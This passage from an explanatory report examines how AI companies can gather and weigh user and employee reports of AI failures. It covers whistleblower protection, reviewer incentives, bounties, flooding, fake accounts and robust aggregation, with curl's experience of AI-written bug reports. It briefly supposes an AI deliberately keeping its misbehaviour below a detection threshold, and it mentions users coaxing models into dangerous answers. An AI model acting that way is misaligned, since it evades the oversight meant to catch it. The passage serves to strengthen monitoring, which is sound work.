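The dates of the chats are more useful. Suppose reports of false claims of contact jump on the day of a television item. If the chats described are spread over the past three months, much of the jump must come from people reporting old experiences. If most of them took place after an update released two days before the broadcast, the company should investigate the update. People remember recent chats better than old ones, so the company should compare the dates with those in an ordinary month's reports.

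A news story about one chatbot could make people suspicious of all chatbots, so comparing reports about that chatbot with reports about a competitor's would be less reliable. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* (Maciejewski et al.) found a similar effect in medicine, where news about one drug also increased reports about others that work in the same way.

### Accusations that nobody can check

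An employee might say that a manager told staff to ignore a failed safety test. If there is no record of the conversation, a regulator has only the employee's word for it, and the company may be able to punish the employee for talking.

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró I Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing as a game between a possible wrongdoer, a witness and an authority. The wrongdoer doesn't see what the witness tells the authority, but can threaten to retaliate if the authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes after every report and never otherwise, any intervention proves that the witness talked. The wrongdoer also never has to carry out a threat that works, because the authority doesn't intervene when the witness stays silent.

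Suppose the authority instead intervenes in 60% of cases with a report and 30% of cases without one, and one witness in ten reports. After an intervention, the probability that the witness talked is only 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.27), or 18%. To keep the threat credible, the wrongdoer would often have to punish people who had stayed silent, which is a burden on the wrongdoer and gives witnesses less reason to obey. To protect witnesses this way, the authority has to ignore some true reports and investigate some innocent people. Random inspections by a regulator could similarly make it harder for an AI company to infer that somebody had talked.

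Waiting for a second accuser as a safeguard can make accusations less informative. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) considers someone with several opportunities to commit an offence, each seen by a different witness. The punishment is severe, and a judge convicts if it is likely enough that the person committed at least one offence. Witnesses want offences punished but risk retaliation, especially if the accusation fails. Some also have private reasons to want a conviction or to prevent one.

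In the model with two witnesses, the judge convicts only if both accuse. An offender who knows this commits at most one offence. Anyone who sees an offence can therefore infer that the other witness saw nothing and probably won't support them, so they have less reason to speak. Someone who saw nothing but holds a grudge has more reason to accuse, because the other witness is more likely to have seen an offence. Accusations become less reliable evidence of guilt, and offences become more common. With more witnesses, even the combined reports contain less information.

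Pei and Strulovici find that judging each accusation separately avoids the problem. A lighter punishment can also avoid it, if it makes the judge willing to sometimes convict on one accusation, but offenders may then offend more than once.

These results depend on premises that fit some AI reports much better than others:

| Premise | User's report, with a stored transcript | Employee's accusation against a manager |
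|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify the accusation | Mostly false, since experts can read the chat | Often true |
| The accused holds back to avoid a second accuser | Unlikely for an ordinary fault in a model | Possible |
| Witnesses fear being the only accuser | Weak for most users | Strong |
| The punishment is severe | Not necessarily, since the company can start by investigating | Often true |

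An ordinary fault affects many chats, so if one user has experienced it, others are more likely to have experienced it too. This makes it reasonable to count users' reports together. In Pei and Strulovici's model, one person's experience instead makes it less likely that others have had the same one, and the same problem would arise if an AI deliberately limited its misbehaviour to stay below a known threshold.

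A transcript shows what the assistant wrote, but not whether a user who seems distressed is acting or what happened after the chat. An outside monitor with only a screenshot may not even know whether the chat took place.

### Paying reviewers to agree

Having experts check every transcript is expensive, so a company might pay reviewers with less expertise and use their agreement as a measure of quality. In a later abstract on aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues treat how to reward good reports as an open problem. They also point out that the people who report aren't a random sample, so rewards could change who reports as well as how carefully they do it.

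The simplest reward is to pay two reviewers $1 each whenever they give the same answer. When dangerous chats are rare, say 1 in 100,000, this encourages reviewers not to read the chats. Two reviewers who always answer "fine" will agree every time and miss every dangerous chat.

*Peer prediction* is a family of methods that pay people for agreeing in a way that rewards informative answers. One version subtracts the agreement that two people would get by chance:

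payment = (1 if they agree on the same chat) − (1 if their answers on two different chats match)

Someone who always says "fine" gains nothing from this. Their answer matches the other reviewer's just as often on different chats as on the same one. If two equally good reviewers make independent errors, and π is the prevalence, their average payment is:

2 × π × (1 − π) × (sensitivity − false-flag rate)²

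The table compares the two rewards for reviewers who, when they read carefully, have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-flag rate of 5%. As in the earlier example, 10% of the filtered chats are dangerous.

| What the two reviewers do | Simple reward, all chats | Simple reward, filtered chats | Peer prediction, all chats | Peer prediction, filtered chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "fine" without reading | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
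| One reads, the other says "fine" | $0.95 | $0.88 | $0 | $0 |
| Both read carefully | $0.91 | $0.88 | $0.00001 | $0.10 |

Peer prediction rewards careful reading of both filtered and unfiltered chats, but the reward on unfiltered chats is very small. To pay an average of $1 a chat, the company would have to multiply the stakes by about 89,000, so a reviewer could win or lose about $89,000 on a single chat. On filtered chats, stakes of about $10 would be enough. The method could therefore work for paid reviewers of suspicious transcripts, but not for random monitoring of a rare danger. It also can't directly reward a user who was the only witness to a private chat, because there is no other report to compare theirs with.

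Reviewers can also earn money by agreeing on the wrong thing. Suppose 20% of the filtered chats contain swearing, and both reviewers call exactly those chats dangerous. They would earn an average of $0.32 a chat, three times what they would earn by looking for danger. Mixing in anchor cases and paying for correct answers on them would make this less profitable.

### Bounties, penalties and feedback

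A company can also pay a *bounty* for each report that experts confirm. Write B for the bounty, L for the penalty for a rejected report, c for the cost of the effort and p for the reporter's own estimate of the chance that experts will agree. Someone who cares only about money will report when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L + c, or:

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

If the effort is worth $1, a $500 bounty gives these thresholds:

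| Penalty for a rejected report | Chance of success that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| $5 | 1.2% |
| $50 | 9.3% |

Without a penalty for wrong reports, reporters would gain from sending them in even if only one in 500 were correct. At two minutes per report, experts would spend nearly 17 hours checking 500 reports to confirm that one.

A penalty removes many of these reports but can also drive away volunteers. Suppose a volunteer expects no payment but values the satisfaction of reporting a real danger at $20. With no penalty, they will report whenever they have more than a 5% chance of being right. A $50 penalty raises that threshold to 73%. Reviewers' mistakes can drive away more volunteers, since a person can be certain of what they saw and still lose money.

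It is better to punish only provable dishonesty, such as an altered transcript. Even this wouldn't remove the problem of waiting for a second accuser, because Pei and Strulovici's results still hold when false accusers sometimes get caught and punished.

Bounties also encourage people to provoke the model, and provoked failures don't show how common a fault is in ordinary use. A company should pay only for the first clear demonstration of each new behaviour, and should leave bounty reports out of the counts it uses to detect whether a behaviour is becoming more common.

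Feedback costs less than a bounty and may keep volunteers reporting. Several of the users Zhang and colleagues interviewed said they had become less willing to flag because platforms ignored them or never told them what had happened. One had learned to "pick and choose" what to flag. Another didn't flag a post because she expected the platform to dismiss it as opinion. Without feedback, users may therefore send fewer reports, mostly of obvious cases, but a company looking for rare dangers also needs reports of subtle ones. Interviews can't show how many more reports feedback would bring, though.

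The evidence that feedback makes reports more accurate is even weaker. La Gatta and colleagues' participants didn't measurably improve without feedback, but the study had no comparison group that received it. Shim and Jhaver had 2,936 Americans flag posts through one of 54 simulated designs. A text box gave people a stronger sense of having a say, and showing the platform's rules made the process seem more transparent. The study measured perceptions of fairness, so these results don't show that people would report the right things.

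Feedback should at least tell reporters whether a person read the report and whether the transcript supported it. Explaining which details persuaded the reviewer would teach honest reporters more, but it would also help people write convincing false reports.

Rewards and feedback won't help much if people are afraid to report. One participant in Zhang and colleagues' study received abusive messages after speaking out against a post and flagging it, and another worried about which staff could see her identity. A company can accept anonymous reports and keep reporters' identities from the team responsible for the model. An employee accusing the company itself needs a way to report to somebody the company doesn't control.

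## How can an alarm withstand a flood of false reports?

*Flooding* means sending many false or irrelevant reports on purpose. Someone who does this to an AI company's reporting system could have any of four aims:

| Aim | Who might want it | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Cause a false alarm | A competitor, or users who want an older model back | Matching reports push a statistical test over its threshold |
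| Bury a true alarm | Someone who benefits from the dangerous behaviour | True reports become a smaller share of the total |
| Corrupt reporter weights | Someone planning a later attack | The company trusts the attacker's accounts, or stops trusting honest ones |
| Exhaust reviewers | Someone who wants the company to stop listening | Experts run out of time before they reach the true reports |

The tests that decide when to raise an alarm account for reports that cluster by chance, but not for false reports filed deliberately. In the betting test described earlier, a company testing 20 features would raise an alarm once the imaginary stake reached 400. The stake would seldom get that high by chance, but twelve false reports in a row about chats with memory switched on would be enough to raise it that far.

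Burying a true alarm takes more reports. Suppose an attacker adds 10,000 irrelevant reports about the new version in the earlier comparison of model versions:

| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about the new version | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Reports of false claims of contact | 30 | 30 |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 6 | 3 |
| Chance that 500 random checks include none of the 30 | 22% | 47% |

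The flood halves the ratio and doubles the number of reports to review. With slightly more than 20,000 irrelevant reports, the ratio would fall below 2, the minimum for a signal under the criteria of Evans and colleagues. But there would still be 30 reports of false claims of contact, so a CUSUM on that cluster alone would react as before. This is a good reason to monitor counts of specific behaviours as well as ratios.

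Experts' time is harder to protect. Under the plan for 200 checks a day, a report from someone with little or no track record had a 5% chance of being checked. If 10,000 false reports arrived from new accounts in one day, that chance would fall to about 0.4%.

### What happened at curl

Reports can overwhelm reviewers even when most are accurate. This happened to curl, an open-source program for transferring data that has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes the early machine-written bug reports in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). In one report, the supposedly faulty function didn't exist, and the crash and debugging session were invented.

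Attempts to discourage these reports mostly failed. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg added a question about AI use to the submission form. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

The curl project stopped paying for bug reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

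The reports then came back in large numbers. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that they are now typically correct, if much too wordy, and that ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws. He adds in his slides that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security risk. Several people often run the same tools and send the same finding. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and better ones take longer.

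In October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for roughly a week, and the team then had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to handle, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If each report took one person a working day, ten a day would keep at least ten people busy. The following month, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent one email listing 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, notes that the service itself rated 44 of the 45 as low severity.

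The project now sorts reports by severity. Over the last few years, its team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions below "high". Since 26 October, reporters have had to post these lesser problems publicly, where anyone can help assess them, while serious ones stay private (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). An AI company could also sort reports by severity, but it couldn't publish the minor ones because its evidence consists of people's private chats.

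A filter that discarded machine-written text would have helped the curl project at first but would now hide real vulnerabilities. AI companies will probably see the same change as more users have a model write their complaints. It is better to judge a report by the quality of its evidence.

### One person, many accounts

Banning people didn't work at curl because they could easily open new accounts. Security researchers call false identities controlled by one person *Sybil accounts*, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur shows that a computer network without a central operator can't reliably exclude these accounts unless a trusted authority links each identity to one person or machine.

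Two of Douceur's results are useful for designing a reporting system. First, if the system tests newcomers one at a time by demanding some effort or resource, an attacker can pass the test, free the resource and use it again for the next identity. A company that asks for a phone number should therefore keep a record of the numbers people have used. Second, if a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for them, q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.

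An AI company issues its own accounts, so it can act as the trusted authority if it is willing to check who people are, but an outside monitor with a public web form usually can't. If either identifies people by email address, it is in effect trusting email providers to limit how many addresses one person gets.

A simple majority vote can fail even when honest accounts outnumber false ones. Suppose 100 honest people judge the same transcript and 80 get it right. An attacker needs only 61 false accounts to outvote them, because the other 20 honest people also vote for the wrong answer. Once false accounts outnumber honest ones, the attacker wins even if every honest person is right.

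A system can better withstand false reports if it weights people by reputation. In a simulation in *Flow-based reputation* (2012), an attacker created as many false accounts as there were real users, and the target still kept about 40% of its reputation. The attack was less effective when the system started with more users it already trusted.

### Treating colluders as outliers

Most research on this problem assumes that several people, some of whom may be working for an attacker, label the same items. The methods therefore suit a crowd of paid or volunteer reviewers, but not users' reports about their own private chats.

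The simplest defence is to drop the most extreme answers. In the earlier example, the tenth of raters who always answered 10 raised the average by 0.7. Dropping the highest and lowest tenths of the ratings cuts that error to about 0.4. Some error remains because the ratings dropped from the bottom are honest. The strategic raters gain almost nothing by answering 8 instead of 10, since their answers are still near the top.

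Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, prove that this *truncated mean* is the best possible method when raters give yes-or-no answers, the honest ones are all equally accurate, and the company knows the maximum number of liars. "Best" means having the smallest worst-case error compared with an ideal method that knows how the honest answers relate to the truth. The proof holds only if the share of liars is below a threshold that depends on how accurate the honest raters are. The error that liars add has an upper bound roughly proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ), where γ is their share of the raters, so going from 10% liars to 30% multiplies that bound by six.

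A more elaborate method drops extreme values when estimating each rater's skill. In the one-coin model, the product of two raters' skills can be calculated from how often they agree. Say rater 1 has a skill of 0.8, and four other honest raters have skills of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.56, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.32, and dividing each by the other rater's skill gives 0.8 every time. A comparison with a liar might give 0.1 instead. The average of all five results is 0.66, but dropping the highest and lowest brings it back to 0.8.

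In practice nobody knows the other raters' skills either. The algorithm in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) starts with a guess at everyone's skill and repeats the calculation until the estimates settle. Each time, it drops up to F of the highest results and up to F of the lowest, where F is the largest number of liars the company expects among the people who share items with any one rater.

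Ma and Olshevsky prove that this recovers every honest rater's skill if the raters' work overlaps enough. For any two separate groups of raters, someone in at least one group must share items with at least 2F + 1 raters outside that group, so that at least one comparison remains after the algorithm drops 2F. If the company assigns work at random, the guarantee holds when about 16% of raters are liars, even in a crowd as large as the world's population. If raters choose their own items and their choices rarely overlap, the theorem may not protect against even a few liars.

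The method did much better in tests than its proof guarantees. Ma and Olshevsky replaced randomly chosen workers with adversaries in 17 public datasets and compared their algorithm with 12 other methods. It made the fewest errors on 16 of the datasets. The exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable to begin with. On several large datasets, the algorithm was the only one that still worked when about half of the workers were corrupt. Without added adversaries, it wasn't always the best method.

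It also uses the one-coin model's single accuracy figure for each rater, which is too crude when dangers are rare. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) avoids this by using the full Dawid-Skene model. If honest raters err independently, the table of agreement rates follows a fairly simple mathematical pattern. The paper's algorithm separates raters who fit the pattern from those who don't.

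To identify which group is honest, the algorithm must be given either that most raters are honest or that one particular rater is. With one trusted rater, it outperformed the other methods for most shares of adversaries, including some above half. It requires more than four honest raters for yes-or-no questions, and there is no proof of how many adversaries it can withstand.

The algorithm's most worrying failure was missing colluders who lied about only a small share of the items and otherwise behaved like honest raters. In a simulation where 30% of the raters did this, it put everyone in one group and so missed the attack. Someone who wants to hide a rare danger needs to lie about only a few chats, so the algorithm would miss them in the same way.

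Random spam is a much smaller problem than collusion. Ueda and colleagues added false workers to four datasets until they supplied half of all labels. When the false workers answered independently at random, Dawid-Skene remained accurate because it estimated that their votes carried no information. When they all gave the same random answer to each item, its accuracy dropped sharply on every dataset. Inverse-propensity weighting consistently helped, probably because the false workers had labelled every item and so received low weights. An attacker who spread the same labels over many accounts might avoid those low weights.

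### A few trusted checks

Most raters don't need to be honest if the company checks some items itself. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a crowd in which perhaps only a minority of raters are reliable, and the rest may collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The task is to find the highest-rated share of the items, which here would be the most dangerous chats.

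Reliable raters roughly agree, so they should form one large group with similar ratings. If at least 20% of raters are reliable, there can be at most five separate groups of that size, and the company can compare each group's ratings with its own on a few random items. The company needs some outside check when reliable raters may be a minority, because attackers could copy the honest raters' behaviour perfectly but apply it to the wrong items, and the ratings alone would not show which group was honest.

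Suppose there are two groups of reporters, one honest and one dishonest, and the honest group is right 80% of the time when they disagree about a chat. If experts check 11 disputed chats and trust whichever group is right more often, they will choose the wrong group only about 1% of the time. This error rate doesn't depend on how many accounts the dishonest group has.

The general theorem is much less practical than this. Write α for the share of reliable raters, β for the share of items the company wants to find and ε for the error it will accept. Leaving out constant factors, the work required is:

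ratings by each rater: 1 / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

ratings by the company: ln(1 / (α × β × ε)) / (β × ε²)

The number of ratings needed from each rater and from the company doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. But with 20% reliable raters, 10% dangerous chats and an accepted error of 0.1, the formulas give about 12.5 million ratings per rater and 6,000 by the company. Steinhardt and colleagues say the number per rater could probably be lower. At the prevalence in the running example, the company would have to provide about 150 million ratings. The theorem also assumes that raters receive items at random and that reliable raters make independent errors.

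Expert verdicts also let Detective cope when spammers are the majority. Public leaderboards that rank AI models by visitors' votes have a harder problem, because votes are preferences, with no correct answer to check them against.

### Influence that accounts have to earn

Another approach is to limit how much harm any new account can do. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an algorithm, the Influence Limiter, that measures how much each person's past ratings improved or worsened the system's predictions. It then caps the harm a person's next rating can do at the good their earlier ratings have done, plus a small starting allowance.

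If the system can tolerate total damage c from an attacker with n accounts, it gives each account a damage allowance of c/n. The attacker's combined net damage then can't exceed c, however the accounts behave and however few honest users there are. But the system also ignores part of what honest newcomers report. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost per honest person grows with the logarithm of n/c, and that no method can do fundamentally better. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, any system with this protection has to ignore honest people completely.

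The algorithm depends on later feedback about whether each rating was right. A film recommender gets this feedback when the user rates the film, but an AI company gets it only when an expert reads the chat, and the attacker is trying to use up experts' time. If the company would accept 100 wasted checks from an attacker with 10,000 accounts, it could give each new account a 1% chance of one check. Honest newcomers would get the same 1% chance, which is far too low when most true flags come from newcomers.

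The guarantee also limits only the immediate harm from each rating, and it treats all harm as interchangeable. Under the Beta-Bernoulli scores described earlier, an account could raise its estimated precision from 5% to 24% by sending five accurate reports about trivial faults. Its owner could then use that reputation to support a false report of a serious danger. A company can reduce this risk by keeping separate scores for serious dangers, changing scores only after expert checks, and restoring older scores if it discovers an attack.

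These methods protect against different attackers and need different outside information:

| Method | Liars it can withstand | What it needs | Main weakness for rare dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean (Guo and Kong) | A limited share, below half | An upper limit on the number of liars | Several people must judge each chat |
| Dropping extreme skill estimates (Ma and Olshevsky) | About 16% in theory, about half in some tests | A mostly honest crowd whose work overlaps | One accuracy figure per rater |
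| Grouping raters by agreement (Traganitis and Giannakis) | More than half in some tests | One trusted rater, or an honest majority | Misses people who seldom lie |
| Trusted checks (Steinhardt and colleagues) | A majority | The company's own ratings of random items | The number of checks grows as dangers get rarer |
| Influence limits (Resnick and Sami) | Any share, but a limited number of accounts | The truth about each past rating | Ignores most newcomers |

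### Checking reports against the logs

An AI company can detect a made-up transcript because it ran the real conversations and can compare the transcript with its own copies. Most other organisations lack this defence. If the report button attaches the conversation's number automatically, software can do the comparison in a moment.

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 reports in the flood described earlier contain invented chats, and the other 1,000 come from real chats in which the attacker provoked the model. Suppose also that 5% of honest reports don't match any record, because the user deleted the chat or used a setting that stores nothing. If the company keeps only reports that match a record, it is left with 9,500 honest reports and 1,000 provoked ones about the new version. If it filters reports about older versions the same way, the proportional reporting ratio rises from 3 back to about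 5.4.

The company should keep the unmatched reports, because 500 of them are honest. They may also come disproportionately from people with the most sensitive conversations, who have good reasons not to leave a record. The company should still send a small random sample to an expert, who can ask the reporters for more evidence.

Outside monitors don't have the logs. They can ask users for a public link to a chat that the company hosts, but some users won't want to publish a private conversation. They could also ask the company to confirm each transcript, although it might have an interest in saying no. It would be better if the company digitally signed each chat when a user exported it. Monitors could then check for themselves that nobody had changed the text, without telling the company who had complained.

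A genuine transcript can still mislead, because the reporter may have spent hours coaxing the model into giving the dangerous answer. The company can find some evidence of coaxing in its logs, including custom instructions that a screenshot leaves out and earlier failed attempts from the same account. It can also search unreported chats to find out how often ordinary users meet the same behaviour.

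Reports of provoked behaviour shouldn't count towards an alarm about ordinary use, but they may still need a response. If an answer contains usable help with a biological weapon, it hardly matters whether a competitor obtained it. People who test models in good faith also provoke them, so the company shouldn't treat provocation as proof of an attack.

### Limits, and the honest people they hurt

Matching reports against logs makes flooding slower, because each false report then requires a real conversation. The company can slow an attacker further with limits on accounts and reviews, but they all affect some honest reporters:

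| Defence | What it makes harder | Honest reporters it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring payment or proof of identity | Opening many accounts | People without money or documents, and those afraid of being identified |
| Limiting reports per account | Sending many reports from one account | Charities and crisis workers who pass on other people's cases |
| Limiting checks per group of similar reports | Filling the queue with one story | Victims of a real, widespread failure |
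| Checking a random sample of the queue | Controlling which reports experts read | People with an urgent case, which may wait or go unread |
| A separate route for known experts | Blocking every true report at once | Newcomers, who get fewer of the checks |

**Identity costs and rate limits** work best together. If each account can send five reports a day, an attacker needs 2,000 accounts to send 10,000 in a day. At $5 per account, that would cost $10,000, enough to stop a prankster but not a determined company or government. The attacker can reuse the accounts the next day. Curl lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once. A similar limit on unresolved reports would make sense for ordinary users, with a higher one for charities that have a good record. A very strict limit could block someone like Allan Brooks, who had to write to OpenAI repeatedly.

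**A cap on each group of similar reports** keeps one story from taking all the experts' time. Experts might read 20 randomly chosen reports from a group each day. If all 20 are false, at most about 14% of the group is likely to be true, so the experts can move the group down the list but should not delete it. An attacker could exploit the cap by sending false reports that imitate a real danger. If 30 true reports were hidden among 10,000 of these, 20 random checks would miss all 30 about 94% of the time. The experts should therefore start with reports that match a stored chat and show no sign of provocation.

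**Random sampling** gives every report some chance of being checked, so an attacker can't guarantee that a particular true report goes unread. It works better if the company samples separately from new accounts, established accounts and unmatched reports. Ten thousand reports from new accounts then make it less likely that other new users' reports will be checked, but don't affect the chances for people who have used the service for years.

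**A separate route for known experts** keeps working when false reports overwhelm the public form. Aisle, a security company that uses AI tools, found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, more than any other group or individual. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits its detailed, accurate findings and the skilled people who check them. An AI company could reserve a fixed number of daily checks for reports from organisations like Aisle. It should also reserve some for the public form, because a new danger may first affect people whom no organisation represents.

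A real emergency can look much like an attack. A system that automatically suppressed sudden bursts of matching reports might have hidden the complaints about the flattering version of GPT-4o. The limits should therefore apply to how many reports experts read. The company should still keep and count every report, with separate totals for verified and unverified ones.
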